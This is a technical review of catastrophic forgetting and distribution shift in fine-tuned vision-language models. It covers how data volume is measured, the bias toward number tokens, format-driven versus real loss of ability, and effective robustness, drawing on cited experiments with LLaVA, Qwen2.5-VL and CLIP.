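# Catastrophic forgetting and distribution shift when fine-tuning data for vision-language models is scaled up

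## How vision-language models are fine-tuned and how data volume is measured

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes both images and text as input. It can answer a question about a photograph, read a scanned form or match a picture to a caption because it was trained on very large, mixed collections of images and text. Developers who need a model to do one task well, such as reading clock faces or counting objects, usually start with a broadly trained model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of that task. The original model is called the base model, and the task is called the target task.

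Adding fine-tuning examples usually improves performance on the target task but can reduce it elsewhere. Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of general ability, meaning performance on benchmarks that the fine-tuning data does not cover. Distribution shift is a difference between two datasets in what occurs and how often. A fine-tuned model may do well on images like those it trained on but poorly on photographs from another source. Sometimes performance on the target task also falls. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025) found in *SFT or RL?* that a model fine-tuned on 126,000 worked visual problems scored lower on reasoning tests than the same model fine-tuned on 25,000.

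### The parts of the model

A generative vision-language model, which produces text, has three parts. The vision encoder turns an image into a sequence of vectors, each describing a region of the image. The projector, a small network, converts those vectors to the format of the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes the image and text as one sequence and generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

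These parts differ greatly in size. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, fine-tuned the open model LLaVA-OneVision on five tasks. Its vision encoder has about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets), its projector about 20 million and its language model about 7.6 billion. Most of the language model consists of two kinds of block, which alternate through 28 layers. Self-attention blocks, with 0.8 billion parameters in total, carry information from one position in the sequence to another, for instance from an image region to the word that names it. Feed-forward blocks, also called MLPs, have 5.7 billion in total and process each position separately. Every block adds its output to a running sum, and the final sum determines the probability of each possible next token. Changing any block's weights can therefore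 alter answers unrelated to the target task.

Contrastive models such as CLIP match images with text rather than generating text. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and training moves each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from the vectors of other captions. To classify a photograph, the user encodes a set of candidate labels ("a photo of a heron", "a photo of a stork") and chooses the one whose vector is closest to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no training on those particular labels. The vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, a generative model from Alibaba, also starts with its own CLIP-style training, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). Experiments on CLIP are therefore relevant to the vision encoder of a generative model, but they provide little information about its much larger language model.

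### From pretraining to fine-tuning

Pretraining gives the model its broad abilities. Qwen (2025) describes four pretraining stages for Qwen3-VL, a later Alibaba model. The first trains only the projector, on 67 billion tokens. The next two train the projector, encoder and language model together, on about a trillion tokens each. The last uses 100 billion tokens to extend the model to very long documents and videos. The team mixes in text-only data to preserve the language model's skill with text, so forgetting is already a concern during pretraining. Before release, the team trains the model further on worked reasoning, on the outputs of stronger models and with rewards.

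Fine-tuning on a target task uses far less data. Zhu and colleagues used five training sets with 107,910 examples in total, from 5,994 for bird species to 36,140 for counting, and trained on each example once. *MARS* (Cho, Jang and colleagues, 2026) calls this specialist fine-tuning and distinguishes it from generalist fine-tuning, which teaches a newly assembled encoder and language model to follow visual instructions. The distinction matters when interpreting experiments on forgetting, because a newly assembled model has little general visual ability to lose.

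The commonest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given answers token by token. For an input $x$ (the image and the question) and a given answer of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training minimises the loss

$$\text{loss} = -\left(\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_T\right),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to token $y_t$ after reading $x$ and the answer's earlier tokens. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss; one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Tokens of the question usually do not count. The loss rewards this particular wording, so a correct answer in different words still produces pressure to change.

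Training computes the loss on a small batch of examples, then shifts every trainable weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One round of these shifts is an update step, and the learning rate scales their size. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) point out in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that at a learning rate of zero, the model neither learns nor forgets.

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains the model on answers that it has sampled itself, weighted by a reward. The common algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. For each question the model produces a group of answers, and a rule or a second model scores them. Chen and colleagues, for instance, reward a matching digit in a counting question, a matching option letter, an equivalent mathematical expression, or the overlap between a predicted box and the true one. Each answer's advantage $A$ measures how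 far its reward lies above or below the average of its group. Training then maximises

$$\text{mean of } \min(\rho A,\ \bar{\rho} A) \;-\; \beta K,$$

where the mean runs over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers in the group. Here $\rho$ is the probability of a token under the current weights divided by its probability when the model sampled it, and $\bar{\rho}$ is the same ratio clipped to a narrow band around 1. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio far from 1 in a single round. The last term, with a constant weight $\beta$, is a penalty on the KL divergence $K$, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the current model and a reference model, typically the model at the start of this training. SFT as written above has no such brake. Its answers also come from outside, from people or from another model, and may be ones that the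 base model would hardly ever have produced.

Either method can update all the weights or only some. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction. Where the model has a weight matrix $W$, the tuned model uses

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

with $B$ and $A$ two thin matrices, $r$ their rank and $\alpha$ a scaling constant. For a matrix of 3,584 by 3,584, a size that occurs in LLaVA-OneVision, full fine-tuning adjusts 12.8 million numbers and LoRA at rank 64 about 459,000, or 3.6%.

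Although LoRA trains only a small share of the weights, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* that it achieved a median 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss in text-only models. Its best learning rate was about $10^{-3}$, against roughly $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning, so a learning rate is hard to interpret without knowing which weights it applies to. In vision-language models, the encoder and the language model also converge at different speeds. Cho and colleagues report that developers nevertheless tend to give both the same rank and then adjust separate learning rates by trial and error.

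### Four meanings of "more data"

Data volume, properly speaking, is the number of distinct fine-tuning examples. In practice "more data" also covers more update steps, more repetitions of the same examples and more sources. One full pass through the examples is an epoch, and for $N$ distinct examples, $E$ epochs and batch size $B$,

$$\text{update steps} \approx \frac{N \times E}{B}.$$

In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained text-only models with LoRA on 1,000 examples for 10 epochs at batch size 128, or about 78 steps. A run on 20,000 examples for 3 epochs at the same batch size would take about 469 steps. It would have twenty times the distinct examples, six times the steps and less than a third of the repetitions of each example, so any of these could explain a difference in results between the two runs.

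No choice of settings removes the problem entirely. With the batch size fixed, choosing any two of the number of examples, epochs and steps determines the third. Training on both sets for 10 epochs would take 78 steps for the smaller set and 1,563 for the larger. A run of 78 steps could instead cover 10,000 distinct examples once, rather than 1,000 examples ten times. Chen and colleagues trained on each of their sets for about one epoch (190 and 985 steps), so the number of examples and the number of steps both grew fivefold. They also selected the smaller set for answers that were hard to predict, so the two sets differed in composition as well as size.

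Equal steps may still be unfair to the larger set. Cho and colleagues measured how many steps the encoder and the language model each took before validation performance stopped improving, using models built to the LLaVA-OneVision design. They fitted the time for each module $i$ as

$$t_i = k_i\, r_i^{\gamma_i} D^{\delta_i} + E_i,$$

where $D$ is the dataset size, $r_i$ the LoRA rank and $E_i$ a fitted constant unrelated to epochs. Time to convergence rose with $D$ and fell with rank. Stopping both runs at the same step can therefore catch the larger one half-trained.

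The learning-rate schedule can also confound comparisons between dataset sizes. Many runs lower the rate along a cosine curve that reaches zero at the final step. At step 78, the rate is zero in a 78-step run but still about 93% of its peak in a 469-step run. Harada and colleagues switched to a constant rate when they compared 1,000 examples with 20,000, to isolate the effect of dataset size.

How data volume is measured can change a study's conclusion. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fixed the total number of training steps, which they call the update budget, and traded distinct examples against epochs. A text-only model trained for 128 epochs on 400 long reasoning examples beat the same model trained for one epoch on 51,200 by 12 to 26 percentage points on competition mathematics and graduate-level science.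 O'Neill and colleagues, also using text-only models, got an apparently opposite result, but they measured loss on unseen examples rather than accuracy. At an equal number of passes, replacing repeats of 5,000 examples with 10,000 fresh ones lowered that loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Kopiczko and colleagues also saw the loss rise with repetition, even as the share of problems solved went up. An experiment that reports only loss can therefore favour fresh data where one that reports accuracy favours repetition.

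The number of sources is harder to measure. *LoopVL* (2026), a generative vision-language model, is fine-tuned on four sources, but the largest supplies 77.3% of the tokens and the smallest 1.5%. By a common measure of diversity (one divided by the sum of the squared shares), this mixture is equivalent to about 1.6 sources of equal size. Doubling the largest source would add many examples but make the mixture less diverse. Examples also vary in length. In the four datasets of O'Neill and colleagues, the number of answer tokens per example differed by a factor of about 20, and each of those tokens contributes to the loss.

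Data volume is also harder to count in reinforcement fine-tuning. A second epoch of SFT shows the model the same text again, but in reinforcement fine-tuning the model samples new answers each time a question is repeated.

### Three curves

To see what added data does, one needs three measurements at each data volume $D$. The first is in-distribution target accuracy, on test examples from the same source as the fine-tuning data. The second is target accuracy on shifted inputs: the same task, with images or questions from somewhere else. The third is general ability, $G(D)$, usually an average over benchmarks unrelated to the task. Forgetting is the general ability of the base model minus that of the tuned model:

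$$F(D) = G(0) - G(D).$$

A negative $F$ means that general ability improved, but some papers use the opposite sign. Joshi and colleagues reverse the subtraction and call the result the retaining delta. Zhu and colleagues also report losses as negative numbers, so their figure of −23.3 corresponds to $F = 23.3$ points. The average can also hide a large loss in one category. Joshi and colleagues test nine categories, including coding, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests. If the score in one category fell by 18 points and the others did not change, the average would fall by only 2 points.

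Shifted inputs and general ability need separate tests. *TurtleAI* (2026) evaluates models fine-tuned to write programs that reproduce simple line graphics. Its tests include hand-drawn versions of the task and ordinary programming problems, and the models did clearly worse on the programming problems after fine-tuning. *Fine Tuning without Catastrophic Forgetting via Selective Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) similarly evaluates CLIP, a contrastive model, after fine-tuning it on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Its tests cover ImageNet itself, shifted image sets such as ImageNet-A, and zero-shot classification and retrieval on other data.

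In-domain and out-of-domain scores can diverge even when no new examples are added. Training *LLaVE* (2025), a model that turns images and text into vectors for search, for extra epochs on the same data raised in-domain scores at first, but out-of-domain scores declined after three epochs. A plot against $D$ therefore needs to specify how epochs and steps are set. The numbers below are invented and assume one epoch at batch size 128, which gives about 8, 78 and 781 steps for the three tuned models.

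| Distinct examples $D$ | Target accuracy, in-distribution | Target accuracy, shifted inputs | General ability $G$ | Forgetting $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 50 | 45 | 70 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 68 | 55 | 69 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 78 | 51 | 63 | 7 |
| 100,000 | 83 | 42 | 54 | 16 |

Between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, in-distribution accuracy rises by 15 points, while accuracy on shifted inputs falls by 13 and general ability by 15. A developer whose only test set comes from the same source as the training data would see steady progress and keep collecting data. Comparing a single tuned model with the base model can also mislead. At 10,000 examples, accuracy on shifted inputs is still 6 points above the base model's but has already fallen 4 points from its peak.

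## Forgetting: lost ability and changed answering habits

A benchmark score can fall after fine-tuning because the model has lost an ability or because its answering habits have changed. For example, a base model might correctly answer "B" to a multiple-choice question about a diagram, then reply "There are 4 arrows" after fine-tuning on counting. The reply is marked wrong, and the forgetting measure $F(D)$ rises just as it would if the model could no longer read diagrams. But the model may still be able to read them and have only picked up a habit of answering with numbers. An ability is lost if the model can no longer work out the answer, and masked if it still can but its output does not show it. A masked ability may come back with a different prompt or a little further training, while the model has to relearn a lost one.

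Several kinds of test can help show whether a model has lost an ability or changed its answering habits. Researchers can train the fine-tuned model on something unrelated and see whether the old scores return. They can change the prompt, answer format or scoring method. They can also check whether the probabilities of particular tokens favour the kind of answer used in fine-tuning.

### Early experiments with LLaVA

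*Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhai, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested four first-generation open vision-language models, including LLaVA, as image classifiers. In this method, named EMT, the model receives an image from a standard dataset and a prompt that lists the possible labels and asks for one of them. GPT-3.5 then judges the reply. The models mostly classified worse than their own vision encoders did alone. Zhai and colleagues called this forgetting, but they compared each full model with one of its components, and the full model may never have learned to put into words what its encoder detects.

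They fine-tuned CLIP on one image collection for up to 15 epochs, and it reached nearly 99% on that collection but declined on the others. They fine-tuned LLaVA for one to three epochs. When they trained only the projector, one epoch on colour photographs improved results on the other photograph collections, but later epochs undid the gain. When they also trained the language model with LoRA, results on other collections dropped within the first epoch.

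In one of these runs, a LLaVA model fine-tuned on handwritten digits was asked to classify a photograph of an aeroplane and answered "The airplane is 8." The answer includes the correct label but adds an irrelevant digit, an early example of a problem studied in much of the later work.

### Which weights to train

Zhu and colleagues trained each model on five target tasks in sequence, covering bird species, counting, medical images, text in photographs and clock faces. After each task, they tested the model on eight benchmarks that the training did not cover, including science diagrams (AI2D), charts (ChartQA), scanned documents (DocVQA) and broad multiple-choice collections such as SeedBench and MMStar. They repeated the experiment on three model families, each time training only certain parts of the network.

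In the table below, the first number in each cell is learning, the gain on each target task immediately after training on it, averaged over the five tasks. The second is the change in the eight-benchmark average by the end of the sequence. Both are in percentage points. The LLaVA-OneVision figures are averages over three task orders, while those for the other two model families come from one.

| Part trained | LLaVA-OneVision | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL |
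|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +29.9 / −27.4 | +31.7 / −32.0 | +17.3 / −17.5 |
| Language model | +31.8 / −23.3 | +36.2 / −35.9 | +16.8 / −24.6 |
| Self-attention projections only | +24.9 / −0.6 | +28.3 / −7.7 | +16.1 / +0.6 |
| MLP blocks only | +31.1 / −15.7 | +34.9 / −16.3 | +17.7 / −10.9 |
| MLP gate and up layers only | +30.5 / −2.1 | +28.0 / −8.7 | +16.8 / −4.6 |

On LLaVA-OneVision, training only the self-attention projection matrices reduced learning by about a fifth and removed nearly all of the forgetting. Training the gate and up layers, two of the three matrices in each MLP block, did almost as well on both measures. The number of trainable weights does not explain this pattern. The gate and up layers have 3.8 billion parameters, and training them lowered general ability by 2.1 points. The vision encoder is far smaller, yet training it alone lowered general ability by 10.8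 points, with a learning gain of only 9.6 points.

The size of the drop differs between model families, but the families are not strictly comparable because Qwen2.5-VL was trained at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, four times the rate for the LLaVA-OneVision language model. Although Qwen2.5-VL improved on average, its counting accuracy fell from 58.6% at the start to 47.0% after the stage that trained its language model to count.

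The amount of data does not explain the losses either, at least at this scale. Zhu and colleagues also tuned LLaVA-OneVision's language model on each task separately, starting from the original model each time. Training on 34,602 examples of reading text lowered general ability by 0.7 points, while 36,140 counting examples lowered it by 7.7. Clock reading lowered it by 4.6 points with only 11,520 examples. In both counting and clock reading, every answer is built around numbers. This is only a possible explanation, because the five tasks also differ in their images, so Zhu and colleagues went on to measure the bias towards numbers directly.

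### A probe for number words

The probe asks how strongly a model leans towards number words when nothing in the task calls for them. It uses 100 images from a captioning collection and a list $C$ of 38 numeric tokens, such as "2", "two" and "Twenty". At each checkpoint the model writes a caption for every image, always choosing the likeliest next token. The numeric-token bias after training step $s$ is

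$$\text{NTB}_s = \frac{1}{100} \sum_{I} b_s(I), \qquad b_s(I) = \frac{q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_n}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the caption that the model generates for image $I$, and $q_j$ is the highest probability that the model assigns to any token in $C$ at position $j$, given the image and the caption so far, whether or not it outputs that token. $b_s(I)$ is the average of $q_j$ over the caption, and the bias is the average of $b_s(I)$ over the 100 images. For example, if a caption has ten tokens, "2" has probability 0.5 at one position, and numbers have almost zero probability at the others, then $b_s(I)$ is about 0.05.

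During training on counting, the bias surged when Zhu and colleagues tuned the whole language model or all of the MLP weights. It stayed near the base model's level when they tuned only self-attention. Across checkpoints and methods its Spearman correlation with forgetting was 0.84. (Spearman's coefficient compares rankings: 1 would mean that the checkpoints fall in exactly the same order on both measures.)

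After 1,000 training steps on counting, the model with tuned MLP blocks captioned one image "There are 2 photos in the photo." An MLP-tuned model captioned a picture of knitted boots "There are 2 boots that are grey and orange." It had evidently recognised the boots and their colours, but the training had changed the kind of caption it wrote.

The correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The points come from successive checkpoints of a handful of runs, and in the runs that forget, bias and forgetting both increase during training. Anything else that grows with training would correlate with them too. Changing the suspected cause and measuring the effect is a better test, and the down projection offers a way to do this.

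### Why freezing the down projection limits the bias

An MLP block contains three weight matrices, called gate, up and down. For the vector $x$ at one position in the sequence, the block adds to the running sum

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad a_i(x) = \phi(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x).$$

The vectors $g_i$ and $u_i$, which come from the gate and up matrices, and the fixed smooth function $\phi$ determine how strongly unit $i$ responds to the input. When it responds, the unit adds the vector $d_i$, which comes from the down matrix, to the running sum in proportion to its response. LLaVA-OneVision has 18,944 such units in each block.

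The network scores each token $v$ by taking the dot product of the token's vector $w_v$ with the final running sum. Leaving aside normalisation and the effect on later blocks, unit $i$ therefore adds $a_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot w_v)$ to the score of token $v$. If training can change $d_i$, it can easily lower the loss on counting examples by turning $d_i$ towards the vectors of the number tokens. But many units that respond to counting questions also respond to other inputs, and they will then raise the scores of number tokens there too. If $d_i$ is frozen, training can only change which inputs the unit responds to and how strongly.

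Freezing limits the bias but doesn't eliminate it, because training can still make a unit that already favours numbers activate too easily. When only the gate and up projections of Qwen2.5-VL were trained, its average score across eight benchmarks still fell from 75.8 to 66.1 during the counting stage.

Zhu and colleagues report that they first suspected an output bias, then predicted that freezing the down matrix would reduce forgetting, and only then ran the experiment. That order counts in favour of their explanation, as does their comparison of layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, most of the change in token scores came from MLP blocks, mainly those in the last four or five of the 28 layers. When they froze the last five layers and trained the other 23, the model learned about as well as before and most of the forgetting disappeared.

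Two results are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Training only the last five layers produced little forgetting but also little learning, so those layers do not create the bias by themselves. Self-attention blocks also add to the running sum, through their own output matrix. Freezing that matrix too changed the effect on general ability only from −0.6 to +0.2, while learning fell from 24.9 to 14.9 points. Freedom to change what is added to the running sum is evidently not enough to cause the damage, which also depends on which block is adding to it.

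### Scores below chance

The stage-by-stage results for Qwen2.5-VL contain some of the clearest evidence of masking, and it is visible without access to the model's probabilities. On a four-option test, a model that knew nothing but still named a letter would score about 25%, so a score far below that means the model has stopped giving letters. The figures below are from the run that trained the whole language model.

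| Benchmark and usual answer | Base | After birds | After counting | After medical images | After text reading | After clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D (letter) | 82.9 | 77.4 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 75.6 | 56.9 |
| SeedBench (letter) | 74.1 | 71.7 | 0.0 | 21.9 | 61.8 | 51.8 |
| ChartQA (number or word) | 83.2 | 41.9 | 49.1 | 67.0 | 65.1 | 68.2 |
| DocVQA (text from the page) | 94.4 | 49.6 | 23.4 | 76.3 | 89.9 | 65.8 |

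The bird task is multiple-choice, and the model answers it with a letter. After training on it, the model's scores on multiple-choice benchmarks had barely changed, while its chart and document scores had roughly halved. Training on counting next reduced the multiple-choice scores to zero but raised the score on ChartQA, where many answers are numbers, by 7 points. A change in the preferred form of answer explains both results, whereas it is hard to see how learning to count objects in photographs could erase all knowledge of science diagrams and also improve chart reading.

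A score of zero like this shows that the answers took the wrong form, but not how much of its ability the model retained. A model that has stopped answering with letters may also have lost the ability to interpret the diagrams.

### Superficial and essential forgetting

In *SEFE*, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2025) call the two possibilities superficial and essential forgetting. Superficial forgetting is a departure from the expected answer format, such as giving an option's text or a box's coordinates when the question asks for a letter. Essential forgetting is a wrong answer in the expected format. Superficial forgetting can hide essential forgetting, so they argue that format errors must be addressed before measuring what the model knows.

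Their experiments trained LLaVA-1.5, before its general instruction tuning, on a sequence of eight tasks with different answer formats. Forgetting here means the drop in accuracy on a task after the model has learned it, so it concerns recently taught skills rather than the general ability of a base model. With ordinary LoRA training, final accuracy averaged 41.59% across the eight tasks, and accuracy had fallen by an average of 28.62 points since each task's own training.

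They then rewrote 20% of each training set into four other formats (drawn from yes/no, multiple choice, short answer, brief explanation and detailed explanation) without changing the number of examples. Final accuracy rose to 47.88% and the average change shrank to −20.26 points. Rewriting 10% or 80% instead gave similar final accuracies of 46.93% and 46.85%. When they also penalised changes to the entries of the weight update that had moved most on earlier tasks, final accuracy reached 58.57% and the average change was −10.45 points.

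The experiment does not support using these steps to divide the original 28.62 points into about 8 for format, 10 for knowledge that the penalty protected, and 10 for knowledge still lost. Mixed formats also make successive tasks more alike, which may protect knowledge, as Chen, Cong and colleagues point out. The penalty may also limit changes in style.

For another estimate, the study scored the same answers both by exact match and with a language model that judged whether each answer showed the right knowledge. By the model's judgment, ordinary LoRA training changed the average score by −16.74 points, so a good part of the measured loss depended on the scoring method. When all weights were trained, the two scores differed widely on single tasks. For example, final accuracy on school science questions was 2.95% by exact match and 73.46% by the model's judgment.

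Exact matching overstates the loss of knowledge, but the judge understates it because it scores answers too high. On the task of drawing a box around a named object, the fully tuned model scored 0.00 by exact match and 77.75 with the judge, which worked from the text of the answers. Chen, Cong and colleagues also found that the judge often gave high marks to a bare, irrelevant "Yes".

Changing the prompt is an even easier test, and the evidence for it comes from text-only models. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kotha and colleagues in which a different prompt restored capabilities that seemed lost. Such a recovery suggests that the model still had the ability, because a prompt doesn't change the weights and so can't teach the model anything lasting. A failed prompt proves little, since another one might have worked.

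### What a recovery proves

Zhu and colleagues looked for an output bias because benchmark scores recovered after unrelated training. When they trained the whole language model of LLaVA-OneVision, its average across eight benchmarks fell from 76.4 to 66.4 after the counting task, then rose to 74.3 after the medical task. Training on medical questions gives the model no practice with charts or scanned documents, but the answers are more varied than counts. The bias toward numeric tokens grew as scores fell and shrank as they recovered. Scores also rebounded in another task order, where the bird task followed counting.

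The most obvious explanation is that training on the medical task restored access to abilities the model had never lost, but the model may also have relearned part of them. Every target task involves answering a question about an image, so some of what the model learns from it will carry over to the benchmarks. A gain after further training therefore combines restored access and relearning in unknown proportions.

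In one run on LLaVA-NeXT, Zhu and colleagues trained only the vision encoder and projector and left the language model frozen. The average score on eight benchmarks fell from 59.8 to 8.2 after training on birds and to 2.3 after counting, then rose to 44.7 after the medical task and 55.0 after text reading. The language model's weights did not change, so an acquired preference in its MLP blocks cannot have caused the drop. Perhaps the encoder and projector had begun to produce vectors that the language model could not use, and later training corrected this. Whether the recovery counts as restoring access to old abilities or teaching them again depends partly on how those terms are defined.

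A score can even recover to above its starting level. In *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained four models that both interpret and generate images on a sequence of seven tasks, using LoRA for one epoch per task. On MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, the score of one model, Chameleon, fell from 37.63 to 20.70 after a captioning task and later reached 63.36. Restoring access to abilities the base model had already shown would bring the score back only to about 37, so the other 26 points must come from something the later tasks added.

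The later tasks need not have taught Chameleon visual skill. It started with very low scores on several tasks, including 9.41% on science questions, and may never have answered reliably in the expected form. If so, the low scores partly hid the base model's ability, and the later tasks taught it how to respond. The base score, which is the reference point for $F(D)$, can therefore also understate what a model knows.

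A second model in the same study, JanusPro, recovered on one test but not on another. Its MMBench score dropped from 84.82 to 17.53 after the captioning task, then returned to nearly its peak. Its score on MMMU, a harder test of reasoning about images, was 32.18 before any training and fell from 24.92 to 15.72 during the sequence, a decline that MMBench alone would not have shown. Wang and colleagues suspect that the captioning task harmed the model's ability to follow instructions.

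Recovered recall shows that a model has regained access to old knowledge only if the new training data could not have retaught it. Palit and colleagues met this condition by training text-only models on invented biographies. A model first memorised facts about two groups of fictitious people, then trained only on new people, with answers drawn from the same range as one group's. Recall of the other group collapsed, partly returned as training on the new people continued, and then declined again, more slowly and lastingly. Facts about the new people could not have retaught the model where an old one was born, so the knowledge must have survived the initial collapse.

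Palit and colleagues also found the opposite case, in which knowledge survives but recall does not return. Fine-tuning OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained text-only model, on facts about real products lowered its recall of older facts, and further training never restored it. But when they removed a single direction from the change in each weight matrix, the model could again recall most of the old facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. A lack of recovery is therefore poor evidence that knowledge has been lost.

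The speed of relearning is a further test of whether a model has lost an ability. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) applies this test to models that control robots from images and instructions. After performance on an earlier task fell sharply, minimal fine-tuning on that task often restored it, in fewer steps than the original training had taken. This suggests that part of the knowledge had survived. The comparison is not quite even, because the model had trained on an additional task before relearning, and that training alone could speed up learning.

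If forgetting were only a fixed preference for certain tokens, subtracting that preference from the model's scores would fix it without retraining. Yang (2026), in *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, tried this on 14 pairs of text-only models, each a base model and a version with further training. For each pair, he fitted a constant bonus or penalty for each of the 4,096 most common tokens and measured how much of the lost accuracy in predicting web text these adjustments recovered. He also fitted adjustments to the base model and subtracted their gain, because such adjustments can slightly improve any model.

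The token correction recovered less than 10% of the loss in every pair. Adding a temperature, a single number that makes all predictions more or less confident, raised the best result to 36%. The models with further training on mathematics had lost the most and recovered about 1%. Even partial recovery is weak evidence about the cause, because the same correction recovered 29% in a small simulation where Yang damaged a model with random noise that contained no token preference.

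These results are evidence against the simplest version of the output-bias account, at least for text, but the models may still have a bias that depends on the request. The correction applies the same bonus or penalty in every context, so it could not stop a model from answering caption requests with counts without also suppressing numbers where they belong. Yang also tests only how well the models predict ordinary web text, not whether they can still answer questions.

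## Distribution shift in images, questions and answers

Researchers use the term distribution shift for three different changes. Each can occur without the others, so they need separate names. Training shift is the change from the pretraining data to the fine-tuning data. Test shift is the change from the fine-tuning data to the inputs the model receives in use. Output shift is the change from the base model's answers to the fine-tuned model's, such as when the fine-tuned model starts captioning photographs with counts.

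### Three kinds of shift

Microscope images of blood cells are an example of training shift. In *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned a collection of such images, BSCCM, into ordinary multiple-choice questions with six options, asking for the cell type. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 18.15% correctly, little better than the 16.7% expected from guessing. The images were unfamiliar despite the familiar question format. Training shift is a relation between two datasets, so it exists before the first update step changes the model's outputs. If the test images come from the same collection, there is no test shift.

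A large shift in the training data doesn't always cause forgetting. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, the model scored 84.34% on the cells, while its average on unrelated benchmarks fell only from 61.82% to 61.19%.

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) reports that a CLIP model with no fine-tuning classified 76.6% of ImageNet's photographs correctly, but only 60.9% of a matching set of sketches. Fine-tuning therefore cannot have caused the gap. ImageNet's photographs resemble much of the web data that CLIP trained on, so someone who fine-tunes CLIP on them and then uses it on sketches faces little training shift but a large test shift. In vision-language models the text can shift as well, and *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) distinguishes changes in the images, in the text and in both together.

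Output shift can occur even when inputs and accuracy stay the same. Suppose a base model sees a photograph of a heron with lettered options and replies "B" half the time and "heron" the other half, both correct. Fine-tuning on similar photographs with lettered answers might raise the share of "B" to 90%. Accuracy is unchanged, but the KL divergence between the two models' answers is

$$K = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51,$$

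where zero would mean identical shares.

According to *RL's Razor* (2025), this divergence, measured on inputs from the new task, reliably predicts forgetting. In one of its experiments, models label handwritten digits and several labellings count as fully correct, so models can reach the same accuracy at different distances from the base model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link in text-only models. Across models, methods and datasets, the correlation between the divergence and the drop on other tasks was 0.52, which leaves nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

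### Effective robustness

Much of the early work on test shift concerned image classifiers, for which only the images can change. When researchers tested many ImageNet models on both ImageNet and a shifted test set, they found that one accuracy predicted the other closely. Effective robustness, a measure introduced by Taori and colleagues, is a model's accuracy beyond that prediction:

$$\rho = a_{\text{shift}} - \beta(a_{\text{ref}}).$$

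Here $a_{\text{ref}}$ is accuracy on the original test set, $a_{\text{shift}}$ is accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta$ is the curve fitted to ordinary models. For ImageNetV2, a later re-creation of the ImageNet test set, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(a) = 0.9225\,\text{logit}\,a - 0.4896, \qquad \text{logit}\,a = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

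An ordinary model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet should reach about 69% on ImageNetV2. A model with the same ImageNet accuracy that reaches 72% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of about 3 points. A model can gain accuracy on shifted images and still lose effective robustness if the gain is smaller than its improvement on ImageNet would predict.

Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers that had been pretrained on large labelled collections and tested them after every epoch. Effective robustness rose, peaked and then declined, even while accuracy was still improving on both the original and shifted test sets. By the end of training, it had disappeared on ImageNetV2, though some remained on two other shifted sets. Models trained from random weights never had a significant amount. A larger and more varied pretraining set raised the peak, which suggests that the robustness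 came from pretraining and that fine-tuning reduced it.

The same study shows that preventing forgetting does not necessarily preserve robustness. After a small network pretrained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Replay, which mixed ImageNet examples into the fine-tuning, kept that accuracy at 63% but did not improve the network's effective robustness on shifted CIFAR-10 images.

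### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues found a way to recover much of the lost accuracy without further training. Their method, WiSE-FT, averages each weight of the base model, $\theta_0$, with the corresponding weight of the fine-tuned model, $\theta_1$:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the base model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the fine-tuned one. The table shows the accuracies of the base and fine-tuned versions of a large CLIP model. Putting those accuracies into Andreassen and colleagues' formula gives the prediction for ImageNetV2 and the effective robustness. The last column is an average over five shifted sets, including sketches, artistic renditions and photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them.

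| CLIP model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Predicted ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 76.6 | 70.5 | 64.7 | 5.8 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 76.9 | −0.1 | 68.6 |
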